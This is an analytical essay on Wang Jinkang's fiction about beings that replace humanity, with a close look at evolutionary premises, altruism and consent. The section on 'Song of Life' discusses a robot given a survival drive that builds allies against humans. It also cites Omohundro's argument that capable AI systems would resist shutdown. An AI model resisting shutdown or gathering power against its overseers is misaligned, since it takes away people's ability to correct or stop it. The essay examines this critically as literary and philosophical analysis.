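# Wang Jinkang on evolution and the replacement of humanity

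## Wang Jinkang and his view of evolution

Wang Jinkang (王晋康, born 1948) is a Chinese science fiction writer and former petroleum engineer. Since 1993 he has written about people who meet beings that surpass them: humans with a computer in the brain, a robot that wants to live, a sprinter with cheetah genes. A successor here is any being, whatever its origin, that takes over the place humans now hold. Wang's characters argue about whether to join such beings, fight them or hold them off for a while, and a view of evolution underlies their arguments.

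Zhao Haihong (2013), in *王晋康*, gives the fullest account of Wang's life. Wang finished secondary school in 1966, hoping to become a theoretical physicist, just as the Cultural Revolution began. He spent three years in a Henan village, then made wooden casting patterns at an iron mine and worked in a diesel engine factory. In 1978, after China restored its university entrance examination, he entered Xi'an Jiaotong University, and from 1982 he designed heavy vehicle chassis for the oil industry. He started writing fiction by accident, after making up stories for his ten-year-old son, who liked science fiction. He sent one that the boy had praised to *Science Fiction World* (科幻世界), then China's only science fiction magazine. The magazine printed the story, "Adam's Return", in May 1993, when Wang was 44, and it won a first prize in the Galaxy Award, the genre's highest honour in China.

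He won again in each of the next five years. Yao Haijun, the magazine's editor, has called the 1990s "the Wang Jinkang era". By Zhao's account, the era of Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, replaced it after 1999. Wang won fourteen Galaxy Awards over his career, according to Xu Yanli (2022) in *科学 理性 哲学*. In 2019 he announced that he had written his last novel, but a later one, *Xingge Sandie* (行歌三叠), about a superintelligent AI, won first prize among the novels at a science fiction contest in March 2026, according to Peng Chao (2026) in *当AI安排好一切，人类会幸福吗*.

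### Core science fiction

In *漫谈核心科幻* (2011), an informal essay, Wang described the kind of fiction he was trying to write, which he calls core science fiction (核心科幻). He treats science fiction as a fuzzy set, which works belong to in varying degrees and which shades into fantasy, detective stories and romance. Works with a degree of membership above roughly 0.8 form the core. Their beauty comes from the scientific system itself, with science or nature as a "hidden author". They treat impossible events rationally, and their protagonist can be humanity as a whole. Wang does not rank core works higher as literature (*1984* falls outside the core), but he thinks that without them science fiction would dissolve into neighbouring genres.

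In the essay, Wang also proposes testing a story's central idea by asking whether the plot would collapse without it. His example is a story by He Hongwei in which a girl loves two men "at the same time" on the time-sharing principle of a computer. The plot depends on that principle. Ideally, the idea is also scientifically correct in the weak sense that present science cannot refute it, even if nobody can confirm it. Wang names his own novel *Cross* (十字, 2009) among the works that pass.

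These rules leave a hero rather little to decide. When a plot depends on a law of nature, a character can discover the law, delay its effects or suffer from them, but cannot change it through courage. Zhao praises "Adam's Return" for avoiding the stock ending in which humanity wins. Wang told the magazine *Locus*, in its *Spotlight on* interview, that he often begins with an idea and organises the story and characters afterwards. According to Zhao, Wang admits that this gives him a rather uniform cast of idealistic scientists. Because the author chooses the law, a story can show what would follow if the law held, but it is not evidence that the law does hold.

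### Four premises, and what they leave out

Readers have to piece Wang's view of evolution together, mostly from things his characters say. It comes to four premises.

1. *Selection has no goal and no favourite species.* The heroine of *Cross* tells a reporter at her trial that every living thing on Earth has come through four billion years of brutal trial and error, and that humans are latecomers with no right to sentence any of the others to death. Trial and error follows no plan, so the goal drops out along with the favourite.
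2. *Selection works on groups and spares no individual.* This too comes from *Cross*, where the "God" who cares for the group and not for the individual is nature.
3. *Moral codes belong to their time.* In *Humanoid* (类人), a novel about manufactured people, a character grants that certain laws will go one day, as mountain water ends in the valley. Liu Cixin quotes the passage in an appreciation printed beside Wang's *以润物细无声方式浇灌科学之树* (2023). He adds that in *Escape from the Mother Universe* (逃出母宇宙, 2013) a cosmic disaster makes polygamy and extreme dictatorship reasonable.
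4. *Nobody can stop technical change for long.* "Adam's Return" ends with a resister who has accepted the implant, and "Song of Life" with a woman who can hope only for a delay. Here Wang's own experience points the same way. He was at the university in Shenzhen at the centre of the gene-edited babies affair on the day the news broke, and he told Zhu Shaojie, in *王晋康:中国科幻文学 将到达新的高度*, that he had written about altered genes over a decade earlier without expecting to live to see them.

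It does not follow that anything will replace humans. Replacement requires three more conditions. First, something must do what humans do and do it better, as measured by survival and reproduction rather than cleverness. Second, it must last, either because it strives to or because people keep choosing to become it. Third, it and humans must be unable to share the same niche. Wang invents the brain implant in "Adam's Return" and the robot's urge to live in "Song of Life" to meet these conditions. These inventions are the central ideas of the stories, in the sense of his 2011 essay, and no theory of evolution contains them.

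The premises give even less support to the claim that humans *should* give way. If evolution gives no species special standing, it gives the successor none either, so nobody can appeal to evolution on the successor's behalf. The third premise, that moral codes belong to their time, does not help, because it gives the successor's code no better standing than the human one. Inevitability does not settle the matter either, since doctors treat patients even though everyone dies. The claim needs an added value, such as that more intelligence is better whoever has it. Wang seems to add a different one. Liu Weiping (2021) reports in *惊奇·忧思·法自然* that Wang has conceded that he thinks about the future from humanity's side and cannot put the ecosystem at the centre.

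### *Cross* and the medicine of balance

*Cross* starts from the same premises but ends in coexistence. Its heroine, Mei Yin, belongs to a secret society of scientists founded by an American epidemiologist named Dickson, who worked out its creed one night under an acacia tree in Africa, after watching the wildebeest migration. Ma Junfeng and Wang Yanxun (2022), in *敬畏自然 万物共生*, explain that the creed rests on a contrast between "God's medicine" and "human medicine". God's medicine is natural selection, which removes the animals that fall ill easily, keeps the resistant ones and so holds the living world in a stable balance. Human medicine starts from concern for the individual patient. Dickson does not want to abolish human medicine, but he wants doctors to practise it without destroying the balance.

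The society calls its method low-intensity arson. It argues that some decades after smallpox is eradicated, no one has any immunity, so a pox that returned through evolution or malice would meet a population without defences. A mild strain in circulation would keep immunity alive, and a virus that was allowed to survive would be less likely to be deadly. So Mei Yin smuggles smallpox out of Russia, spends years weakening it in a plant she has built in China, and puts it on a birthday cake in the orphanage she supports. The girl she loves most is left with a scarred face, a doctor dies, and Mei Yin goes to prison. Years later a terrorist sprays smallpox over Japan, and the weakened virus saves the population.

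Wang had tried a cruder version in *The Balance of Life* (生死平衡, 1997). In it, a Chinese folk doctor, Huangfu Lin, defeats a smallpox attack on a Gulf state with a family drug that rouses the patient's own immune system. His "balance medicine" holds that Western medicine bypasses the immune system to attack the germ directly, so the body's defences weaken while the germ gets stronger. It accepts some deaths so that selection can continue, and would use science to save as many lives as that allows. Readers called the idea dangerous and even fascist. In an essay written with SARS in mind, which Xu quotes, Wang replied in his own name that medical treatment "interferes with and delays the evolution of human immunity".

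Shi Mingwei (2021), in *基于“生态平衡”的灾疫预言*, points out that doctors have always relied on the patient's immune system against viruses, so the neglect that Huangfu Lin complains of does not exist. *Cross* has a related difficulty. A weakened virus trains the immune system of the person who catches it, and that training is lost when the person dies. A live vaccine does the same, except that a circulating virus renews the protection by itself and without anyone's consent. The rescue of Japan therefore supports immunising people, but not letting the susceptible die, which is what "God's medicine" amounts to. Zhao reports that scientists who discussed the novel found some scientific basis in it, though she names none of them.

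Biologists would also question the second premise. When disease kills the weak wildebeest and leaves a hardier herd, selection has acted on individuals, and the herd's health is a by-product. George C. Williams made this point about deer in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), arguing that a herd of fast deer can exist without selection having shaped the herd as a group to be fast. A trait that helps the group but puts its bearers at a disadvantage can spread only if groups rich in the trait outgrow other groups by enough to offset what the bearers lose within each group. Williams thought this was rare. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, in *Unto Others* (1998), argued that it happens considerably more often. The dispute has never fully ended, partly because explanations based on kinship and on groups often predict the same result. Neither view supports the premise Dickson needs,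 that nature looks after the group. Selection can favour traits that ruin a population, and most species that ever lived are extinct.

The moral objection to Mei Yin's plan does not depend on whether the biology is sound. She did not look for volunteers, as Shi points out, and the plan's success does not settle whether anyone may override people's wishes for the good of the whole. Zhao describes a conflict between the species' "greater right to survive" and the individual's "lesser right", which the novel would sacrifice. Wang Jinkang does not hide the harm. The Russian researcher who hands over the virus fears that it could kill hundreds of thousands of people or even more than ten million, and he later takes his own life. Ma and Wang Yanxun think Wang Jinkang makes up for the harm by punishing Mei Yin with prison and loneliness and by letting her save Japan. But he also invented the terrorist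 attack, and without it a man would have died and a child would have been disfigured to guard against a danger that never came.

In Wang's earlier novella *The Death Prize* (死亡大奖), a member of an anti-science group acts on the second premise without Mei Yin's scruples. He sets out to eliminate carriers of fatal hereditary diseases so that they cannot pass the diseases on. Xu detects some sympathy for him in the novella. He and Mei Yin share the premise about groups but differ in how much harm they will do to a person for its sake, and selection has no bearing on that difference.

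### What Wang says himself, and two readings of him

Zhao and Liu Weiping both present the line about God and the group as Wang's own opinion, but each cites the novel for it. Wang has been milder when speaking for himself. During the SARS epidemic of 2003 he published a short essay, "Superbugs" (超级病菌), which Ma and Wang Yanxun summarise. He thought it unlikely that nature would produce a germ humans could not withstand, because the immune system evolves along with viruses. He worried more about people upsetting the balance, and asked them to keep some awe of nature and to repair what they could when they had to disturb it. The essay does not propose infecting anyone for the good of the species. In an afterword to *The Balance of Life* he wrote that the book was science fiction, not a medical treatise, and that he stood by its direction but not its clinical detail. More than twenty years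 later he told *Locus* that he hoped human love could extend to alien civilisations, and quoted the old Chinese saying that human nature is good at its core.

There is less evidence of Wang's views on replacement. The author note *Wang Jinkang*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), describes his stories as often showing more advanced life forms taking the place of humans. Apart from his comments on AI, Wang himself defends only individual premises. Readers infer from his fiction the general claim that evolution will bring a successor to humans.

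In *刘慈欣人民日报撰文谈王晋康*, a November 2026 essay for the *People's Daily*, Liu Cixin argues that science always wins in the end in Wang's work, after many ordeals and heavy losses. In Liu's reading, Wang sees that traditional ethics has historical limits. Liu quotes a question from *Humanoid*: can a dam built by beavers stop humanity's great ship? But he also finds in Wang a fear that the fire of science could burn everything if people handle it carelessly. In his 2023 appreciation, Liu had described Wang's thought as a pendulum that swung towards the ethics of life in "Acting for Heaven" (替天行道), a story about seeds engineered to be sterile, and back towards science in *Humanoid*.

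Liu Weiping agrees that technology is unstoppable in these books, but he also finds a rule in them for judging it, which he takes from the Daoist phrase about following nature (道法自然). By this rule, a technology should preserve the variety of species and the balance between them or, failing that, serve humanity as a whole. "Acting for Heaven" fits the rule well, since the sterility gene escapes and ruins the plants around it. *Cross* and "Superbugs" also fit it well, and "Superbugs" matters most because it is an essay in which Wang speaks for himself.

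Still, the rule fits poorly with the first premise. If selection has no goal, the present balance is only the current state of things, and people need a reason of their own to keep it. In *Cross*, Mei Yin reasons at first that humans have gained more from the biosphere than any other species and would lose the most if it broke down. That is a good reason to protect a balance that includes humans, but it gives no assurance that the balance will last once a successor appears. If Liu Cixin is right about the plots, the balance will not last. The character in *Humanoid* who expects the laws to disappear still wants to build some dams so that the water comes down more gently.

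## Accepting or resisting a successor: "Adam's Return" and "Song of Life"

In both Wang Jinkang's first story, "Adam's Return" (亚当回归, 1993), and his most admired early one, "Song of Life" (生命之歌, 1995), one person confronts a successor to humanity that seems certain to win. The astronaut in "Adam's Return" sets out to fight the successor but ends up joining it, while a scientist's daughter in "Song of Life" takes up a gun against it.

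### The infiltrator

Wang Yadang (Yadang is the Chinese form of "Adam") comes home from an interstellar voyage that, by Xu's account, lasted 202 years. While he was away, people started putting computers into their brains. They call the implant the second intelligence (第二智能), and the people who have it, known as new-intelligence humans (新智人), now make up almost the whole population. A few natural humans still refuse it, including Qian Renjie, the elderly brain scientist who invented it.

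Qian hints to the astronaut, Wang Yadang, that only a man with the implant would be clever enough to find a way to overthrow the new-intelligence humans. He would be using base means for a noble end. Wang Yadang agrees to the operation although, in Zhao's summary, he knows the plan cannot work. Once he has the implant, he decides that he and Qian have been absurd, like the last two old monkeys in the world to refuse fire, and he can only sigh at the decline of the old civilisation.

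Wang Jinkang compares his hero to Li Ling, a Han dynasty general who surrendered in 99 BC to the Xiongnu, the Han's nomadic enemies. The historian Sima Qian defended Li Ling at court, arguing that he must be waiting for a chance to repay the Han, but Li Ling never came back. The parallel fits rather well, as the hero's plan also comes to nothing. Unlike the hero, however, Li Ling had not had a brain operation, and he could explain that he stayed because the emperor had put his family to death.

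The new-intelligence humans are not very alien. In Xueting Christine Ni's English translation, one of them remarks that "you Chinese are so famously frigid", so people with the implant evidently still hold national stereotypes. Robbins (2021) quotes the line in *Chinese Sci-Fi Beyond "The Three Body Problem"*, a review of the anthology that contains the translation. He praises the story's pacing but objects to the ending, which he finds fatalistic and out of touch with people's freedom to choose.

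### What his approval proves

Wang Yadang has lived both with and without the implant, but he may not be a reliable judge of which is better. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that, to find out which of two pleasures is better, one should ask people who know both. This test works only if the experience doesn't alter the witness's judgement, and the implant may have altered Wang Yadang's because it is in his brain.

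The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a similar case in *Transformative Experience* (2014), in which your friends have all become vampires, love it, and urge you to join them. It is hard to know how much weight to give their enthusiasm, because becoming a vampire may be what caused it.

Wang Yadang's approval is strong evidence that the implant is good only if he would have been unlikely to approve of a bad one. Suppose that 95 in 100 people would approve of a good implant after receiving it, and that 90 in 100 would approve of a bad one because it changes what they value. Someone who thought the implant equally likely to be good or bad should then move from 50% to about 51% confidence that it is good after hearing one bearer approve. These numbers are invented, but any two close numbers give much the same result. Asking a billion bearers would not settle the question, since nobody knows how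 many people would approve of a bad implant after receiving it.

His higher intelligence is some reason to defer to him on questions of fact. If the implant had let him work out that the revolt would fail, natural humans would have had a reason to believe him. In Xu's summary, this is roughly what happens. He realises after the operation that resistance is futile, and Xu praises the change as a scientific attitude winning out over a narrow human view. In Zhao's summary, however, he already knew that the plan was hopeless and went ahead in a tragic spirit. If so, he learned nothing new about the odds, but he came to see people who fight for a lost cause as ridiculous rather than tragic. It is much less clear that extra intelligence makes anyone a better judge of that.

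A changed mind may sometimes be able to vouch for its own change. Adults are glad they grew up. People who can read do not wish to unlearn it, and nobody dismisses their view as a product of schooling. But they can point to benefits that an illiterate person can check, such as a letter read aloud. Nor does schooling automatically win approval, since plenty of people hated it.

The only argument Wang Yadang offers is the comparison with the monkeys. But a monkey that tries fire can put it down and reconsider with the brain it had before, which he cannot do. His sigh is better evidence in his favour, because it shows that he still grieves for what he has left, and an implant that simply installed loyalty to the new side would presumably have removed that regret.

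### Ten years on, a hundred days off

Qian seems to have foreseen the problem. He laid down three precepts for the implant, and Liu Weiping describes one of them. After running for ten years, the second intelligence must be able to switch itself off and leave its bearer in a completely natural state for at least 100 days. The bearer alone then decides whether to restart it.

Liu reads this rule as a means of resistance. The regular return gives people a chance to reflect and wake up, and so to struggle against the way technology estranges them from themselves. He compares the right attitude to that of a driver who enjoys the speed but keeps a foot on the brake. In *Break Away from the Shackle of Predestined Road*, Yao (2016) also identifies leaving and returning as one of the story's patterns. The rule extends this pattern from the astronaut to everybody by bringing each bearer home once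 a decade.

This is a good rule because it provides a witness the story otherwise lacks, someone who has lived with the implant for ten years and now judges it without its help. Suppose that 80 in 100 such people would restart a good implant and only 40 in 100 would restart a bad one. One person's decision to restart would then raise an undecided listener's confidence that the implant is good from 50% to 67%, much more than Wang Yadang's approval did. The default is also sensible, since the implant stays off unless its bearer chooses to restart it.

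The rule does not bring back the person who agreed to the operation, though. If the implant stores the memories of those ten years, the natural human wakes up with a gap and cannot compare the two lives. If the brain stores them, ten years of thinking with a computer have shaped it, and he is no longer quite a natural human. He will probably also want his lost brilliance back, much as a smoker wants a cigarette, and that craving does not show that he was better off with it. The 100 days help here, because a preference that lasts through three months without the implant is more reliable than one expressed on the first morning.

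Other people are a bigger obstacle. If the shutdowns are spread evenly, fewer than three bearers in a hundred are off at any time. Each spends his 100 days slower than almost everyone around him, in a world that new-intelligence humans run for one another. Nearly all of them might restart for that reason alone, even if nearly all would prefer a world in which nobody had the implant. Switching everyone off together would let them find out whether they prefer that world, but it would also leave society without the minds it depends on. Qian's rule also works only if beings much cleverer than him continue to obey it.

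Liu's brake therefore works only on individuals. It protects a person's consent to some extent, and it partly answers Robbins, because Wang Yadang will get to choose again. But it does not make technology follow nature, which Liu also asks for. A society could follow Qian's precept exactly and still have no natural humans except people on their 100 days.

The rule also implies an answer to the disputed question of which self should decide. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it but fears he will have lost his ideals by then. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. An infiltrator who expected the implant to change him would have needed a similar arrangement. Qian's rule is gentler, since the earlier self is heard every ten years but has no power to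 bind the later one in between.

### The boy who may not grow up

In "Song of Life", the life scientist Kong Zhaoren has worn himself out building Yuanyuan, a robot that can grow up on its own as a child does. He discovers to his horror that a robot with a survival drive (生存欲望), the urge to stay alive and reproduce, has abilities far beyond any human's. He concludes that such robots would completely replace humans if people let them develop, so he keeps Yuanyuan's mind and body at the age of five.

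By Liu's account, Kong's son-in-law insists on continuing the research and decodes the drive. Yuanyuan recovers his full mind and begins to build up his own side, intending to awaken the survival drive in all robots. Kong shoots at Yuanyuan, whom he has regarded as a son. Kong's daughter, Kong Zheyun (Kong Xianyun in Xu's account), had tried to protect Yuanyuan, but now she picks up the gun her father has dropped and goes to kill her "dear little brother". She hopes to delay the age of robots by a century or two and give the old humanity time to prepare. The accounts by Zhao, Liu and Xu all end with her holding the gun.

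### Can a machine inherit the urge to live?

Zhao credits the story with introducing to Chinese science fiction the idea that the survival drive has a material form. If a drive is a pattern in matter, a scientist can in principle read it and write it into something else. She admires this as a courageous idea because it leaves no room for the supernatural in life.

A passage that Xu quotes gives the physics behind it. Entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, rises in the universe as a whole. Life is an orderly arrangement of particles that uses enzymes to lower entropy locally and temporarily, until death ends the process. This is sound as far as it goes, because a living body stays orderly by giving off heat and waste. It suggests that nothing magical separates organisms from machines. But it doesn't explain where desire comes from, since a refrigerator also lowers the entropy inside it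 by heating the kitchen, and it has no urge to continue.

Biologists know of no single survival drive that a decoder could find. Animals have hunger, thirst, pain, fear and lust, each with its own mechanism, and the genes behind them work by building a particular kind of body. A robot without a stomach would gain little from the genetic instructions for hunger. Staying alive and reproducing can also conflict. Pacific salmon die after spawning once, whereas an ageing cat mentioned in the story calmly eats her own kittens.

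Worse for Kong Zhaoren, withholding the drive might protect nobody. Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. If he is right, a robot built only to prove theorems might resist shutdown even without any code from biology. Kong's better safeguard would be the limit on Yuanyuan's intelligence.

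The drive to survive is also not enough to displace anyone, since mice have it too. Yuanyuan does have the superior ability that replacement requires, but Kong more or less assumes that robots and humans cannot share a niche. His precautions make conflict more likely. Yuanyuan wants to live, and Kong has stunted him and is ready to shoot him, so he has good reason to look for allies. Thomas Schelling described the human version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which a householder and a burglar both carry guns. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so for fear that the other will. Kong may still be right about robots, but Yuanyuan's recruiting is weak evidence for his view.

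### What a century or two is worth

Even if Kong Zheyun is right that the end is certain, delaying it could be worth a great deal. Hardly anyone alive on the day she picks up the gun will be alive a hundred years later, so for them a century's delay is as good as a permanent victory. For later generations the gain is finite but large. With eight billion people, a delay of 150 years adds 1.2 trillion years of human life, or 16 billion lives of 75 years each. This assumes the robots would otherwise leave no room for humans. If they would let people live on in comfort, the gain is much smaller.

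The value of time to prepare is harder to judge. Preparation cannot change a fixed outcome, but it might change how that outcome comes about, for instance by getting humans better terms or a say in what the robots learn from them. She could also be mistaken about the outcome, and people would have a century to find that out. Even a one-in-ten chance of coexistence would be a much stronger reason to delay than no chance at all, so the delay is worth most to people slightly less pessimistic than she is.

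Killing Yuanyuan may also not delay a successor for a century, since it does not erase what the son-in-law has worked out. Kong Zhaoren tried to stop the research and failed even within his own family. A determined stranger with the same idea might need a few decades, so the estimate of one or two hundred years seems too long unless the family also destroys the results and keeps quiet about them.

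The delay harms Yuanyuan, and perhaps all the robots who would have lived during it. Anyone who values robot and human lives equally has to count those lost lives against the delay, but it could still be worthwhile. Nick Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify delaying humanity's expansion into space by more than ten million years, because the future could last so much longer. By similar reasoning, losing 150 years matters little if people use them to make sure that the robots who eventually take over have lives worth living. If people only wait, the delay just takes those years from robots and gives them to humans.

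These calculations don't make it easy to shoot Yuanyuan, who is a small boy as well as a robot. Zhao sees Mei Yin, the heroine of *Cross*, as largely an upgraded Kong Zheyun. Both women are ready to harm a child they love for the sake of the species, but Mei Yin's child survives, while Kong Zheyun intends hers to die. Kong Zheyun would also be doing Yuanyuan certain harm to prevent harm that is only predicted, by the man who stunted him.

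### Two choices from one idea

Zhao argues that both stories ask how the old humanity should face a new "humanity" about to take its place in history, and that their protagonists answer in opposite ways. The stories do share that question, but the two characters face different choices.

| | Wang Yadang | Kong Zheyun |
|---|---|---|
| Will the successor win? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a human become one? | Yes, by an operation | No |
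| What carries over from humans? | The person who takes the implant | Whatever Yuanyuan learned in a human family |
| Who bears the cost now? | He does | Yuanyuan does |
| Can the choice be undone? | Perhaps, every ten years | No |
| Who judges it? | A mind that the implant has altered | A natural human with a stake in the result |

Much of the contrast that Zhao finds in the characters' answers comes from the options Wang Jinkang gives them in each story. In "Adam's Return", the astronaut Wang Yadang can save himself by accepting an operation, but Kong Zheyun, the daughter in "Song of Life", can't save herself by giving in. If Yadang had met her little brother Yuanyuan instead, he would have had no operation to accept. If Zheyun's little brother had come home with an implant, she would probably not have reached for a gun.

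Xu explains the difference another way, placing "Adam's Return" under science, which operates regardless of human wishes, and "Song of Life" under reason, which she says works for the greatest benefit of humans. This explains why Kong Zheyun sides with her own kind. It explains Wang Yadang's choice less well, because he can learn from science who will win but not whose side to take.

The timing of Wang Yadang's decision weakens the contrast further. Before the operation he is a resister too, and is willing to use underhand means. He and Kong Zheyun both decide, while their brains are natural, to fight a successor they expect to win, and Wang Yadang stops only after he has become one. His conversion is therefore poor evidence that a clear-headed human would step aside. The first people to accept Qian's implant would be better evidence, since they chose it with unaltered minds. Even their choice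 would need careful interpretation, because each new bearer gave the neighbours a reason to follow.

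## Altruism, competition and the survival of the group: The Ant Life and With Me

In *The Ant Life* (蚁生, 2007) and *With Me* (与吾同在, 2011), Wang Jinkang asks whether a species made unselfish would survive better than humans as they are. Zhao thinks that the first novel raises the question by comparing ant society with human society, and that the second makes some attempt to answer it. Unselfish people who did better than ordinary ones would be a successor to humanity without needing a brain implant, provided they lasted.

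### A village of altruists

*The Ant Life* takes place in an isolated village during the Cultural Revolution, when the state sent millions of school-leavers to the countryside. Wang was one of them, and he has called this the novel he is most satisfied with. Its hero, Yan Zhe, believes that ants owe their success to unselfishness. He extracts an "altruism element" from them and secretly sprays it on the local bullies, then his fellow students and finally everyone. According to Mingwei Song's *After 1989* (2015), the bullies turn kind within days, and the whole village works equally and willingly. The reader learns of this through Yan Zhe's girlfriend, Qiuyun.

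The harmony doesn't last. Liu Weiping explains that the element suppresses people's evil only for a time, and that they come to depend on it. Whoever supplies the next dose therefore has power over everyone else. The villagers also become docile and need somebody to direct them. Yan Zhe takes on this role and suppresses anyone who dissents, for the sake of his paradise. People who received different batches of the element form separate groups with separate interests. They are unselfish towards their own group but kill members of the others.

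The community collapses when Yan Zhe abandons the experiment and disappears. The entry *Wang Jinkang* in the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* (2025) says politics among the leaders dragged the ideal society into anarchy, whereas Song calls the outcome a ruthless dictatorship. Both may be right, since a village where one man makes all the decisions has nobody to keep order once he leaves.

It is less clear that unselfishness caused the dictatorship. Song says that ants need a queen, a king or a dictator, but a real ant queen lays eggs and gives no orders. Deborah Gordon showed in *Ants at Work* (1999) that harvester ants change tasks without a leader, partly according to which other ants they keep meeting. Ants inherit habits that coordinate their work. The villagers have acquired the ants' motives but not those habits, so someone still has to make decisions such as when to plant the wheat.

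Unselfish people could decide this by arguing, as devoted parents argue about schools. But the element seems to take away the wish to argue as well, and this docility is why they need a ruler. The novel therefore makes a good case against altruists who cannot think for themselves, but it doesn't show what would happen to a village of stubborn altruists.

The war between the batches is closer to real biology. Ants recognise their nestmates by scent and often attack workers of their own species that smell wrong. Their altruism evolved within families. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*. Here *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, *c* is the number the helper loses, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is a half, so a gene for giving up one's life can spread if the sacrifice saves three of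 them, but not if it saves only one. For strangers *r* is about zero, so no benefit is large enough and this kind of altruism does not extend to them. Yan Zhe's villagers are mostly not relatives, so the batch number takes the place of kinship in marking who belongs to the group.

Human altruism may have a similar history. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated early human groups in which people could be generous or selfish to their own group, and tolerant or hostile to others. Neither generosity nor hostility did well alone, but the two could spread together, because groups of generous, hostile people won wars. The simulation shows only that this might have happened. If it did, an element that strengthened people's existing altruism might well strengthen their hostility to other groups too.

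### The supply of good gods

Years later Qiuyun returns to the site with her husband, who had no part in the experiment. He doubts that good individuals would add up to a good collective. He dislikes the arrangement itself, in which one wakeful god herds a crowd of happy daydreamers, and would not want to be the god or one of the crowd. He credits Yan Zhe with one sound remark, that there is "no reliable mechanism" for producing one good and selfless god after another.

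If each new ruler has a 90% chance of being good, the chance that seven in a row will all be good is only 48%. Every country has this problem, but in most, a bad ruler faces rivals, strikes and people who work slowly on purpose. The villagers would not resist in any of these ways, so the element makes a bad ruler more dangerous by making his subjects better. Spraying the ruler too would not help much, because he would serve his own batch faithfully but could attack the next one with a clear conscience.

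Oddly, the remark is Yan Zhe's own. He knew the objection and took the job anyway. Song notes that Yan Zhe admits the experiment failed but never doubts that people must practise altruism. These positions are consistent, because one can believe that everybody ought to be unselfish without believing that anybody has the right to make them so. His failure discredits the spraying rather than the principle. Like Mei Yin in *Cross*, who also puts the group before the individual, he never asked for consent.

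Song reads the village as a small model of Mao's China. Yan Zhe shares Mao's wish for a revolution in the deepest part of people's souls. The novel quotes an African visitor who came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise quickly, which ended in famine. The visitor is indignant that Western propaganda calls the Chinese "blue ants" who work under the whip. Yan Zhe, with the best of intentions, then tries to make the villagers like ants.

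The story is a stronger argument against utopian politics because the element works. Mao had to rely on persuasion and fear, whereas Yan Zhe can make people unselfish, and he still fails. Some of his difficulties are technical, and a better chemist might produce a single batch that never wore off, but there would still be too few people good enough to act as gods.

Xu reads the novel as simply demolishing utopia and exposing the evil in people. Song finds it more ambivalent, and the ending supports his reading. The surviving characters live into the reform years, when selfishness brings more wealth and more inequality, and the novel seems critical of that too. Its last part opens with the claim that altruism must be deeply rooted in human nature, because people admire it in ants and keep reflecting on their own depravity. The claim is touching, but people can admire traits they lack, such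 as a bird's ability to fly.

### The price of generosity

According to CUHK, *With Me* won both of China's main science fiction awards for best novel in 2012. It begins with altruism on a much larger scale. An alien civilisation, moved by universal love, seeds other worlds with life and intelligence. One of its envoys raises life on Earth and stays to look after it, and humans come to know him as God. The effort exhausts his home world, which is then destroyed by one of the civilisations it seeded. After a thousand years of wandering, his people recover and choose Earth for their rebirth, but the humans resist them with God as their guide.

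The first half of this history looks like a warning against generosity. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod studied a simpler version of the problem, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, he gets nothing and the other gets 5. Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperate score 30 each, but one who always cooperates loses 0 to 50 against one who never does. Axelrod invited experts to submit programs to play the game, and the winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It also scores 30 with a player who always cooperates, but loses only 9 to 14 against one who never does.

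In these terms, an unselfish species does as well as any other until it meets a selfish one, when it needs to be able to stop giving. God's home world seems to have lacked this ability. Tit for tat would have been difficult for it, though, because a seeded world cannot respond for a very long time and may already be strong when it first shows hostility. A cautious creator would have to give in instalments and keep enough in reserve to survive a mistake, which would make it less generous but hardly selfish.

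### The symbiosis circle

The novel expresses a different lesson through the symbiosis circle (共生圈), the group within which living things cooperate and outside which they compete. In the sentence Zhao quotes, the group morality of living things is goodness, altruism and harmony inside the circle, and evil, selfishness and competition outside it. Jiang Xiaoyuan (2012), in *善可有恶果，恶可有善因*, a review of the novel, gives a milder version in which the first set of traits only predominates inside the circle and the second only predominates outside it. This is easier to believe, since there is also conflict within families and trade between strangers.

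Jiang Xiaoyuan quotes a description of symbiosis within the circle as "enlarged selfishness". When two groups compete for limited resources and one can gain only what the other loses, each group often regards harming outsiders as good. On this view, evil drives civilisation forward, while goodness only regulates relations inside each circle. Zhao calls the idea controversial.

*With Me* argues that everyone alive today descends from killers and cannibals, because early humans exterminated rival tribes and ate human flesh. It also cites wars among male chimpanzees to show that the habit is deep-rooted. Jiang Xiaoyuan thinks readers may recoil from this argument but cannot refute it, because it comes from history. He contrasts it with Liu Cixin's *Three-Body* trilogy, where starship crews slaughter one another in an extreme situation that Liu invented.

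This proves less than he suggests. Everyone alive also descends from people who nursed children and shared food, and ancestry doesn't show which habit did more for civilisation. Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they sometimes groom and feed members of other groups. He also uses the word "evil" too broadly, applying it even to competition that doesn't require destroying a rival, such as two laboratories racing for a discovery.

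The eradication of smallpox is a harder case for the novel. The Soviet Union proposed it in 1958, and the Americans joined in, although each side was preparing to destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Mei Yin would regret the result, but most people count it as progress. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that the two countries had formed a circle against the virus, but would then have to accept that enemies can share a circle for one purpose while remaining enemies for another. And if a circle exists wherever creatures cooperate, then they cooperate inside it by definition, and no historical event could count against the theory.

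### Wolves and lambs

Wang uses a marriage to argue for the theory. Jiang Yuanshan, the main character, has had a streak of evil since childhood, while his wife, Yan Xiaochen, is wholly good. After God has saved humanity, Jiang Yuanshan decides that human interests require him to kidnap God and colonise God's home planet. Yan Xiaochen leads an angry crowd that overthrows him and locks him up. She tells him that no interest, however vital, can justify turning humans back into beasts.

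Her kindness then nearly ruins humanity, and her husband, who has never forgotten the enemy's evil, helps to save it. In her last letter to him, she wishes for a heaven where the good really are rewarded and nobody accepts the results of evil as settled. She asks whether such a place exists anywhere in the universe.

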